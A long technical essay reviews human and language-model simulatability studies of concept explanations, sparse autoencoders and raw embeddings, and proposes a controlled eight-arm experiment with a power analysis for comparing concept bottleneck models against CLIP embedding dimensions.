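Hase and Bansal tested 32 students on two models, one that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicts from a table of personal data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The students studied examples of a model's predictions and predicted its output on new inputs. Then they studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In a second, counterfactual test, they saw an input with the model's prediction and predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input. They did this first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

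Two of the five explanation methods clearly improved accuracy in at least one comparison. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input, raised accuracy on the tabular data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. A prototype method, which shows the most similar known case, raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by about 10 points, from 63%. The researchers report 20 comparisons, grouping the same answers once by type of data and once by type of test. About one in 20 would reach significance by chance, so these two results call for some caution. But most of the confidence intervals extended 8 to 12 points in each direction, so the study could also have missed moderate benefits.

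The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. These ratings did not predict whether students would answer the counterfactual questions correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. An explanation that combined the other four methods had some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve accuracy. The favourable ratings of SpLiCE or PCBM-ReD are therefore weak evidence that their readers could predict a model's output.

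Because the students always did the test without explanations first, some of their improvement could be due to practice. Colin and colleagues avoided this by assigning different people to each condition. Their 1,150 participants predicted the output of image classifiers after seeing heat maps from one of six methods. Each person had three rounds of five learning images and seven test images. A control group saw heat maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image without using the model at all. The table shows average scores over the three rounds:

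| Task | No explanation | Heat map unrelated to the model | Most useful heat map | Utility of the most useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% | 1.34 |
| Leaves of two plant families | 75.2% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 1.00 |

The husky model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and people can quickly see this from a heat map. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where to look but not what matters there. If the model uses the ears to distinguish two similar animals, people can't see from highlighted ears whether it relies on a pointed or a round shape.

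This study did not test concept explanations. There is good reason to expect them to help more than heat maps, because a named concept such as "pointed ears" could supply the missing information. However, the study cites another experiment, with synthetic images, in which neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped people find the features that a model relied on.

The same study also compared Utility with the deletion score, a standard measure of fidelity. Heat maps with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less. High fidelity therefore can't replace a simulatability test when evaluating a concept method.

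### How much people can take in

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people can predict a linear model's output when they see its weights. The model estimates apartment prices in New York. Each participant saw a version with either two or eight features, with or without the weights (such as $350,000 per bathroom). Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for the ten typical apartments in the test, so only the display differed.

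In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight weights did worse than even those who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower apartment prices, had the same outcome. The weights stayed on the screen during the test, so participants could have calculated the predictions exactly, but evidently few did this for every apartment when there were eight weights.

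A linear probe's 512 weights per class would presumably help even less, but the Label-Free CBM's 25 to 35 are also far more than eight. Names make it clearer what each weight refers to, but anyone predicting the output still has to compute the weighted sum.

Predicting the model better did not lead to better decisions either. People who saw the two-feature model's weights followed its predictions for typical apartments no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although following the model would have made them more accurate. The model's price for an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high, and people who could see the weights corrected it less than people who could not. In a later experiment, this difference essentially disappeared when the display labeled the apartment as unusual, so the weights had probably distracted people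 from noticing that it was.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, asked 125 people to predict which of four classes a scene classifier would output. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in each photograph, such as a bed or a sofa, and a computer calculated and displayed how the ticks changed each class's score. One group was shown no concepts and instead saw ten example images that the model assigned to a class.

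| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | not applicable | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column uses the class that scores highest given the concepts a person ticked, not the class the person chose. The researchers selected images for which the correct ticks lead to the model's prediction, so perfect recognition of the concepts would have scored 100%. The shortfall of about 35 points comes entirely from people misjudging which concepts were present.

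The researchers found that concepts gave "little to no advantage" over example images. Individual scores had standard deviations of 22 to 30 points. If the four groups were about the same size, the standard error of the difference between the 8-concept group and the examples group would be about seven points, more than the difference itself. The explanations stayed visible during the test, so the study measured how well people apply an explanation rather than what they learn from it.

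When asked how many concepts they would like, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend a limit of 32. Many concept methods use far more, although showing only a few of them can hide this.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found two reasons why people might learn the wrong rules from a concept explanation. The first is that the explanation depends on the labelled images used to produce it. For one classifier's "hockey arena" class, one image collection led to the concepts grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, and another led to plaything and road. People who learned from these two explanations would make different predictions about the same model's output on a new picture.

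The second is that a concept can be harder for a model to learn than the class it is meant to explain. On CUB, linear classifiers on the features of an image network had a median average precision of 65.9% for the species but only 2.3% for the concepts, adjusted for how common each one is. A model that can barely detect a curved beak probably doesn't recognise the species by it, so someone who has learned to look for the beak will often predict the model's output wrongly.

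### ConSim ranks the raw embedding against concepts

Comparing many explanation methods would take a very large number of human participants, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used language models instead to predict the outputs of the classifiers being explained. These classifiers sort biographies into ten occupations, film reviews into positive and negative, and tweets into emotions.

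They extracted concepts from each classifier's embedding in five ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD) capture as much of the embedding as possible in a few directions. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions that vary independently. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rebuilds each embedding by adding directions, never subtracting them. The fifth method is an SAE. At reviewers' suggestion, the researchers also included a raw-embedding baseline called NoProjection, which treats every embedding dimension as a concept.

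All the units, including the embedding dimensions, got the same kind of explanation. In the simplest version, the prompt listed the five words that most activate each unit and marked the unit's importance for each class with plus or minus signs. Importance was the unit's activation multiplied by the gradient of the class score, which for a linear last layer is the activation times the weight. In one example prompt, an NMF unit with the words "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel" has a plus sign for the class "attorney". In the full protocol, the language model GPT-4o-mini then saw 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and guessed the predictions for 20 others. The classifier was wrong about half of the 40 texts.

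Poché and colleagues ran more than 20,000 tests and ranked the methods by how often each one beat the others under the same conditions. A rank of 1 is best:

| Explained classifier | NMF | SAE | ICA | Raw embedding | No explanation | PCA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classifiers | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| DistilBERT | – | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| T5 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
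| Llama-3-8B | – | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| DistilBERT with ReLU | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| T5 with ReLU | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Overall, the three best concept methods beat the raw embedding, but PCA and SVD did worse than both the raw embedding and no explanation. So extracting concepts from an embedding can make the model easier or harder to predict, depending on the method.

NMF works only on embeddings without negative values, so the researchers made second versions of DistilBERT and T5 by adding a ReLU just before the embedding and training the models further. The raw embedding ranked first for one of these versions and second for the other. For the ordinary versions, it ranked fourth, below giving no explanation at all. The ReLU may have made individual dimensions more meaningful, as in the Sparse CLIP models of Qin and colleagues. CLIP's usual final embedding has no ReLU,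 so the ordinary versions are probably the better guide to CLIP, if results on text carry over to images at all.

The researchers repeated part of the study with two other simulators, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. NMF came first with all three. The raw embedding came second with two of them and third with the other, which put it level with SAEs. But this comparison used only the versions with a ReLU, which favoured the raw embedding.

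The ranking also depended on how the units were described. When Poché and colleagues replaced the five words with labels from a list written by OpenAI's o1 model, the raw embedding tied for first place with NMF and SAEs. These labels were less helpful overall than the five words, so they may have hidden differences between the methods. Another kind of description might change the raw embedding's place again.

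Two details of the procedure may have put the raw embedding at a disadvantage. The researchers chose the best number of concepts for each method on separate texts, from 3 up to 500, while the number of embedding dimensions is fixed. They also included in the prompt only units with more than 5% of the total importance for at least one class. If importance were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, each would have about 0.13%, and the simulator would receive no explanation. Importance is less even in practice, but much of the raw embedding's explanation could still be missing.

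### Simulators that solve the task themselves

A ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. When the prompt used real class names, GPT-4o-mini scored about the same with and without explanations. Explanations clearly helped only when the prompt replaced the names with codes such as "Class_0".

To investigate why, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* with other text classifiers, six datasets and four simulators. The ranking was broadly the same, with SAEs, ICA and a variant of NMF above no explanation, and PCA and SVD near the bottom. But with real class names, concept explanations typically raised the score by only one to three percentage points for three of the simulators. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, scored slightly lower with every kind of explanation. With the main simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, any two methods, including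 the raw embedding, differed by at most about two points on average.

The researchers think the simulators mostly ignore the classifier and solve the task themselves. To check this, they gave the simulators only a description of the task and the class names, with no example predictions or explanations. The scores were still above 0.7 on several datasets.

This is more surprising than it may sound. Suppose there are 100 test texts, and the classifier is right about 50 of them and wrong about 50. A score of 0.7 means that the simulator matched 70 predictions. At most 50 of these can be correct predictions, so at least 20 must be errors, which is 40% of all the classifier's errors. In general, if the simulator matches a share $r$ of the correct predictions and a share $e$ of the errors, then

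$$0.7=\tfrac12 r+\tfrac12 e,\qquad e=1.4-r\ge 0.4,$$

because $r$ cannot exceed 1. A simulator that matches only 90% of the correct predictions must match half of the errors.

The simulators could predict errors of a classifier they had never seen, presumably because the same texts mislead both. A surgeon's biography that mostly describes general hospital work, for example, might look like a physician's to both. If half of a test set consists of the classifier's errors, a simulator that always finds the true label scores 50%, but one that makes similar mistakes to the classifier can score much higher without understanding anything about it. A score of 0.7 with explanations therefore means little until we know the score without them.

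The IMDB film reviews show the opposite case. Given only the class names, the simulators identified the true label more than 90% of the time. But across prompts, with and without explanations, they matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of the reviews. They were labelling the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Telling the simulators to reproduce that output even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

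The content of an explanation did not always affect the score. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, the leading SAE unit for "dentist" had words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". The leading SVD unit had "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", and counted as evidence against "dentist". The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

Explanations may still be useful. They helped most on a dataset of emotions, where the simulator had to distinguish labels such as anger and annoyance. Knowing the task helps less there, so the simulator has more to learn from the explanations. The simulators also had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. A stronger model might make better use of explanations, but it might also solve the task better by itself and so be more likely to take that shortcut. How people predict the model's output depends on what they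 already know. Someone who can't tell two sparrows apart has to learn from the model's predictions and explanations, while an expert can take the same shortcut as the language models.

### Explanations that reveal the hidden class names

Replacing class names with codes was supposed to block this shortcut. A simulator that has to answer "Class_0", "Class_1" or "Class_2" can still recognise a dentist's biography, but it has to learn from the examples and explanations which code stands for dentists.

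But an explanation can reveal which class each code stands for without describing the model. To show this, Poché and colleagues introduced a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which each class's only concept is the class itself. With real class names, the baseline explained the prediction "surgeon" by the concept "surgeon" and did no better than no explanation. With codes, it links Class_0 to "surgeon", so the simulator can classify the biographies itself and translate its answers into codes.

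In the tests with codes, this baseline beat every other method in the comparison, including the raw embedding. Its average score was 2.2 percentage points above the SAE's and 13.8 points above the score with no explanation, even though it contains no information about how the classifier works. Hiding the class names inside the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because "scalpel" or "operating theatre" would still reveal the class.

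The result makes the ranking in *ConSim* harder to interpret. Explanations mattered there mainly when the class names were hidden, which is when an explanation can help by revealing them. In the example prompt with ten occupations, the NMF units have words that nearly name the classes, such as "nurses", "nurse" and "nursing", or "dentistry", "dentist" and "dental". If single embedding dimensions have less coherent words, they will be worse at revealing the hidden names, and this alone could rank them below NMF and SAEs.

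If a classifier of occupations has a direction for dentistry and uses it to predict "dentist", an explanation that says so gives the simulator true information about the model, but anyone would expect the classifier to connect dentistry with dentists. Predicting its errors would require less obvious information, for instance that the classifier also treats any mention of children as a sign of a teacher. The tests with codes cannot distinguish an explanation that provides such information from one that only translates the codes.

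### Vision models

No known simulatability test of a vision model includes a raw-embedding condition, although one may exist. The evidence that the raw embedding ranks below NMF, SAEs and ICA therefore comes entirely from tests on text classifiers, with language models as simulators. Poché and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown people would produce the same ranking.

The shortcuts could also work differently for images. A word list can name an occupation, while the top images of an embedding dimension might reveal a species only to someone who already knows that species. A language model that easily recognises a positive film review may find it much harder to identify a sparrow, and would then depend more on the explanations.

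Several recent studies come close to such a test. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) measured how often people chose the same bird species as the model, whether or not the model was right, which separates predicting the model from identifying the bird. *WeNLEX* (2026) used a vision-language model to predict the output of a chest x-ray classifier, and compared its predictions from the image alone with those from the image and a written explanation. But the vision-language model was given an explanation of the same output it had to predict, so an explanation that simply named the diagnosis would do well.

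In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people predicted the activations of SAE units on bird photographs. They studied five of a unit's top images, worked out what it responded to, and then estimated its activation on other images. The study included only two units, one for bare tree branches and one for water, and took participants 25 minutes on average. Researchers could run the same test on embedding dimensions. But to predict the species the model will output, a person who knows when a unit responds to water would also have to know how much water counts for or against each bird and combine this with the other units.

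## How to design a fair comparison

A fair comparison requires more than adding embedding dimensions to a study of concepts, because concept explanations usually differ from a display of embedding dimensions in several ways at once.

### What an explanation contains

An explanation such as "woodpecker, because of a red head" combines a set of directions in the embedding space, a name and a weight for each direction, and a display such as a bar chart. If people do better with it than with 512 unlabelled decimals, any of these could be the reason. To test whether the directions themselves are better, researchers have to give the embedding dimensions everything else the concepts have: captions from a good captioning model, the same number of top images and the same chart.

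The way concepts are named and laid out can affect scores a good deal. When Poché and colleagues repeated their study of language models as simulators, lists of a unit's most activating words again scored higher than descriptions written by a language model, and a new prompt layout raised the scores for eight of ten prompt types. A method with poor directions could therefore score higher than its rivals because it has better captions.

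*Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows how to control for differences other than the one being tested. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons from each of several language models, then used only the descriptions to predict which new texts would activate each neuron. Accuracy was 87% for a model with sparse activations and 57% for a small ordinary model, where guessing would give 50%. But the sparse model also had many more neurons. An ordinary model of the same width reached 67%, so the extra width may account for about a third of the gap.

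### Length, graders and selection

People can read a chart of five concepts more easily than one of 512 dimensions, regardless of what the bars represent. A fair test therefore shows equal numbers of units in every condition. It also selects those units from the same number of candidates, so that a wide SAE gains no advantage from its size alone.

CLIP often supplies the concept scores, names the units and grades the names. If it gives a mostly red bird a high score for "red wings", a CLIP-based grader will repeat the mistake. The grader should be a different kind of model, or a person. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, had people describe SAE units from six vision models and used CLIP to grade the descriptions. They repeated the grading with six other vision-language models, whose scores had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.94 with CLIP's. The agreement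 is reassuring, but models trained on similar captions may share CLIP's faults.

Researchers can also make a method look good by showing its best units or the easiest images. Random sampling prevents this, but Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that an average over randomly chosen SAE units can mislead, because it gives rarely active units as much weight as common ones. Suppose 990 of 1,000 units are clear but account for only 10% of all activations. A random sample would suggest that 99% of units are clear, while a reader of actual explanations would mostly see the ten obscure ones. Colin and colleagues avoided this by drawing 559 images at random and testing, for each image, the three units that contributed most to the prediction. Their pilot study also showed that testing more units matters more than collecting more answers per unit.

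The form of the question can also distort the comparison. In a common test, people see some images that activate a unit strongly and some that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, presumably because the weakly activating images helped them rule out the wrong answer. With the strongly activating images, an earlier study had found 83% for the first model and 80% for the second. Subtracting each model's baseline leaves 23 points for the first and 26 for the second, which reverses their ranking.

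Finally, concepts can reveal the class names, as in the classes-as-concepts baseline of Poché and colleagues. Including that baseline shows how much a method could gain from revealing them. Using equal numbers of images that the model classified correctly and incorrectly stops people from scoring well just by naming the bird.

### Randomisation checks

Other parts of interpretability research have used similar controls. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and drawing the maps again. Two of the heat-map methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps. A map that barely changes when the weights are randomized can't explain what the network has learned, however convincing it looks. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

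In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. An explanation of how the images relate to their labels should change as a result. Some maps still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and an observer could easily have mistaken them for good explanations. These tests can only rule methods out, because a map that changes with the weights may still be wrong.

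Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs got automatic interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models. Researchers could run the same check on concept methods by applying the whole procedure, including the captions, to an untrained CLIP.

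*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. When a few units had to identify a labelled concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. However, one of the three restrictions is weaker than it sounds, because it only requires each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction can do this and still reach a similarity of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ with a meaningful direction perpendicular to the starting point. Two random directions in the paper's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this SAE could still learn a lot.

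### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a related problem in language research. A classifier trained on a language model's embeddings may label nouns and verbs accurately because the embeddings contain grammar, or because the classifier has memorised each word. To distinguish the two, Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random label and trained the same kind of classifier to predict it, which is possible only by memorising. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. A linear classifier and a small neural network were almost equally accurate on the real task (97.2% and 97.3%), but the linear classifier scored 71.2% on the control and the neural network 92.8%, giving selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5.

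The idea also applies to bird concepts, with species in place of words. A researcher could invent an attribute, assign it to species at random, and train a concept score to detect it, which the score can do only by recognising the species. If a "curved beak" score is 90% accurate and the score for the invented attribute is 88% accurate, the 90% is very little evidence that the first score detects beak shape.

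*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels can produce a trivial task that, unlike the real one, is best solved by pure memorisation. This matters less for birds, since memorising species is the shortcut we want to measure. The invented attribute should still be as common as the real one. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) compared two sets of random properties of words, and a model predicted them better when each word had only a few. Neither set had any meaning, so the difference came from the number of properties per word.

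*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control, shuffling the real labels among cases at the same position in a model's reasoning. The equivalent for birds would be to shuffle the labels of individual photographs within each species. A score that depends on the beak in the picture would then do worse on the shuffled labels than on the real ones, whereas a score that depends only on the species would do equally well on both.

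### SAE features against raw activations in language models

Language model researchers have already compared SAE units with raw activations, the counterpart of a vision model's embedding. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on both for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They first tried several standard methods on the raw activations and kept whichever did best on validation data. They then repeated the selection with SAE-based classifiers added to the options and measured whether the final choice did better on new data.

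It did slightly worse on average, although the SAE classifier was chosen for 14 tasks. SAEs didn't help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or noisy labels either, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. The researchers' blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes promising results for SAEs that repeatedly vanished once they looked for a stronger baseline. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reproduced the lack of an advantage, with SAE units and raw activations both scoring 92.21. A slower way of computing sparse units scored 92.38.

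Smith and colleagues found something similar when they tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on new kinds of requests. A classifier that used about 20 SAE units fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new kinds.

These studies measured how well a classifier performs, not what a person understands, so they don't show that raw activations are equally interpretable. SAEs have done better in tests of interpretability. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, compared 100 random SAE units from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons and found the SAE units significantly more interpretable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) agrees that learned features usually score higher than neurons. But it finds that many units in transcoders, which are sparse networks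 trained to imitate a layer's computation, are nearly copies of single neurons, so the extra training added little for those units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that every new method of this kind should be compared with neurons, because nobody knows how much SAEs add.

### A protocol with eight arms

The following study would test whether concepts help people predict a vision model's outputs better than the embedding does. The model is a linear probe that uses CLIP's 512-dimensional embedding to distinguish two similar bird species. There are ten pairs of species, each with its own probe, and each participant works on one pair.

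Participants first study 20 photographs with the probe's predictions. Then they see 20 new photographs and guess which species the probe predicted. The probe is wrong about half of the photographs in each phase, and participants know this. What they see during the first phase depends on the arm, meaning the group to which chance has assigned them:

| Arm | Shown with each photograph in the first phase | If the CBM does no better than this arm |
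|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Only the prediction | The concepts taught people nothing useful about the probe |
| Raw dimensions | Five embedding dimensions | The embedding's own dimensions work as well |
| Rotated dimensions | Five dimensions of a randomly rotated embedding | Arbitrary directions with captions work as well |
| Nearest neighbours | The five most similar training photographs, with the probe's predictions for them | Examples from the embedding space work as well |
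| Random words | Five random words with their scores | The meaning of the concepts made no difference |
| Class names as concepts | The probe's score for each species | Restating the prediction works as well |
| CBM | Five named concepts | – |
| SAE | Five SAE units | Directions found without a concept list work as well |

The five units have to explain the same probe in every arm. Let $f(z)$ be the probe's score for one species minus its score for the other, and let $u_1,\dots,u_{512}$ be the candidate units, rescaled to equal variance. In the five arms that show units other than class names, one looks for the combination of at most five units that best imitates the probe:

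$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\sum_i\Big(f(z_i)-b-\sum_{j=1}^{512}w_j\,u_j(z_i)\Big)^2\quad\text{with at most five nonzero } w_j.$$

The chart shows the contributions $w_ju_j(z)$. Each arm has 512 candidates and displays five, so a difference between arms can't come from longer lists or larger vocabularies. Participants guess the probe's prediction, not the imitation's, so the CBM arm will rightly score lower if five concepts can't reproduce the probe well.

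Every unit comes with the four images that activate it most. An independent vision-language model captions the raw, rotated and SAE units, using both strongly and weakly activating images. The CBM's concepts and the random words keep their own names, since the names are part of what a CBM offers. If the CBM wins, a follow-up could caption its directions in the same way as the others. If its advantage then disappeared, it would have come from the names rather than the directions.

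The rotated arm can use the standard recipe in *RoFE* (2026), which fills a square matrix $G$ with independent normal random numbers, factors it as $G=QT$, where $Q$ has perpendicular unit columns and $T$ is triangular, and flips signs so that the diagonal of $T$ is positive. A probe with weights $v$ on the embedding $z$ gives the same scores as one with weights $Q^\top v$ on the rotated embedding $Q^\top z$, so any real difference between the raw and rotated arms would come from CLIP's own axes.

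A single random rotation or list of random words could do well by chance. *Worse than Random* (2026), which is about choosing input variables for classifiers, recommends reporting the mean and spread of many random draws. *Beyond Compression* (2026) averages over 20 random matrices in its tests of CLIP. The bird study could divide the participants in each random arm among 20 rotations or word lists.

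CUB is probably too small for this protocol, which needs 20 photographs per pair that the probe misclassifies. The sparrow model of Bogani and colleagues misclassified only about 11 of the 59 test photographs of its two species. A larger collection of bird photographs would be better than weakening the probe until it makes more mistakes.

### Primary outcome and analysis

The primary outcome is the share of guesses that match the probe's prediction, which can be scored without a grader. People's confidence is a poor substitute. In the study by Colin and colleagues, people were most confident about DINOv2's units, but DINOv2 scored lowest on locating what a unit responds to and on agreement between people's descriptions.

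Twenty guesses by one person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. Some photographs are also easier than others. A mixed-effects model accounts for both. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if person $i$ guesses the prediction for photograph $j$, let $a$ be the person's arm, and let $e_j$ be ½ if the probe is wrong about the photograph and −½ if it is right. Then

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{ij}=1)}{P(Y_{ij}=0)}=\mu+\beta_a+\gamma_a e_j+u_i+w_j+s_{j,a}.$$

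The differences between the $\beta_a$ measure how the arms compare on average, and $\gamma_a$ allows an arm to do better or worse when the probe is wrong. The random effects $u_i$ and $w_j$, which Bogani and colleagues also used, represent the person's ability and the photograph's difficulty.

The last term allows an explanation to help more with some photographs than with others. Suppose the benefit of concepts has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across photographs. With only 20 photographs in the study, this variation alone would give the average benefit a standard error of $10/\sqrt{20}\approx2.2$ points, however many people took part. With 200 photographs, the standard error would be 0.7 points. The ten species pairs need a similar term, since concepts may suit some pairs better than others.

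The analysis should include everyone assigned to an arm. Attention checks should be in text that all participants have to read, so that exclusions don't fall unevenly across arms as they did in the sparrow study.

### How many people it takes

Suppose people guess 70% of the predictions with raw dimensions and 75% with concepts. To detect this difference with 80% power, meaning in four out of five such studies, at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

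$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.75\times0.25+0.70\times0.30)}{(0.75-0.70)^2}\approx1{,}250$$

independent guesses. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

If each person makes $m$ guesses and two guesses by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of guesses has to grow by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. For 20 guesses and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each arm then needs $1{,}250\times1.95/20\approx122$ people, or 976 for all eight arms. With a correlation of 0.10, each arm would need 181 people. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a difference between 70% and 73%, would take almost 350 people per arm even at a correlation of 0.05.

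The same arithmetic applies to the sparrow study, which had about 85 people per arm, each judging ten photographs. At a correlation of 0.05, it could reliably detect differences of six or seven points, or about eight after correcting for its six comparisons. Concepts led the bare label by less than this, so the lack of a significant difference was to be expected. On the two photographs per person that the model got wrong, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. Bogani and colleagues had planned their sample size by simulation, which is the better method for a final design. This involves generating artificial answers from the mixed-effects model, analysing them, and counting how often the effect appears. They planned for an interaction between the type of help, the true label and the model's correctness, not for the gap between concepts and label.

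Language models could replace people in a cheaper pilot, but their scores are noisy too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran automatic tests five times on the same sparse autoencoder. For scores based on automatic descriptions, two single runs had to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. For another test, the threshold was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

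### Results for and against concepts

Before the study, researchers should write down what would count as success. A reasonable rule is that the CBM has to do significantly better than both raw dimensions and nearest neighbours, since these explain the embedding itself. It also has to beat random words, because otherwise its advantage may have nothing to do with the meaning of the concepts, and class names, because otherwise its advantage may come only from making the predicted species clear.

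The CBM is less likely to succeed if it must win all four comparisons. With 122 people per arm, each comparison has a one-in-five chance of missing a true difference of five points. About 202 people per arm would reduce that chance to one in 20. If the CBM's true lead were five points in every comparison, it would then win all four at least 80% of the time.

The result would be evidence against concepts if the confidence interval excluded any advantage large enough to matter, say five points or more. The lack of a significant difference would not be enough by itself. With 122 people per arm, the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate. If the CBM led the raw dimensions by one point, the interval would run from −2.5 to 4.5 and rule out a five-point advantage. A two-point lead would not rule it out, because the interval would reach 5.5.

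Mixed results would also be informative. If the CBM beat raw dimensions but not nearest neighbours, that would mean people had trouble with single dimensions rather than with the embedding as a whole. If the SAE succeeded and the CBM did not, that would mean sparse directions help people but a ready-made list of concepts doesn't.

### Is there a single ranking to find?

Some would object that no study can establish which method is more interpretable, because this depends on who uses the explanation and for what. Smith and colleagues' SAEs, for example, were worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests, but they quickly revealed flaws in the training data, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless requests. Someone cleaning a dataset and someone building a detector could reasonably choose different methods. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help mainly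 on unfamiliar tasks, when features are easy to identify, and when users are willing to interact with the model.

How much the choice of test matters depends partly on how different the methods are. Chanin found that automatic tests broadly agreed on the ranking of four very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For four similar ones, the correlation was 0.08, so the choice of test largely decided which SAE ranked first. Colin and colleagues found that locating what a unit responds to and describing it gave similar rankings of vision models, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 between the measures, though they compared only six models. If concepts were far better than embedding dimensions, we would expect this to show in most tasks, but a small advantage could easily appear in some tasks and not in others.

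The best reply is to state the claim for a particular task. For example, the study above could refute the claim that five concepts help people without bird expertise predict a linear probe's choice between two similar species better than five embedding dimensions do. Adebayo and colleagues also judge heat maps by their use for a particular task. A map that doesn't depend on the network's weights is useless for debugging the network, though it may have other uses.

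Developers should choose the tasks and users in advance and publish all the results, so that they can't try many tasks and report only those where their method does best. To support the broader claim that concepts are more interpretable, concept explanations would have to help both novices and experts more than embeddings do, and in tasks such as catching a model's mistakes as well as predicting its output. Perhaps novices would learn more from similar photographs and experienced birdwatchers more from named features. In that case neither kind of explanation would rank first overall, but developers could choose the one that suits each group.
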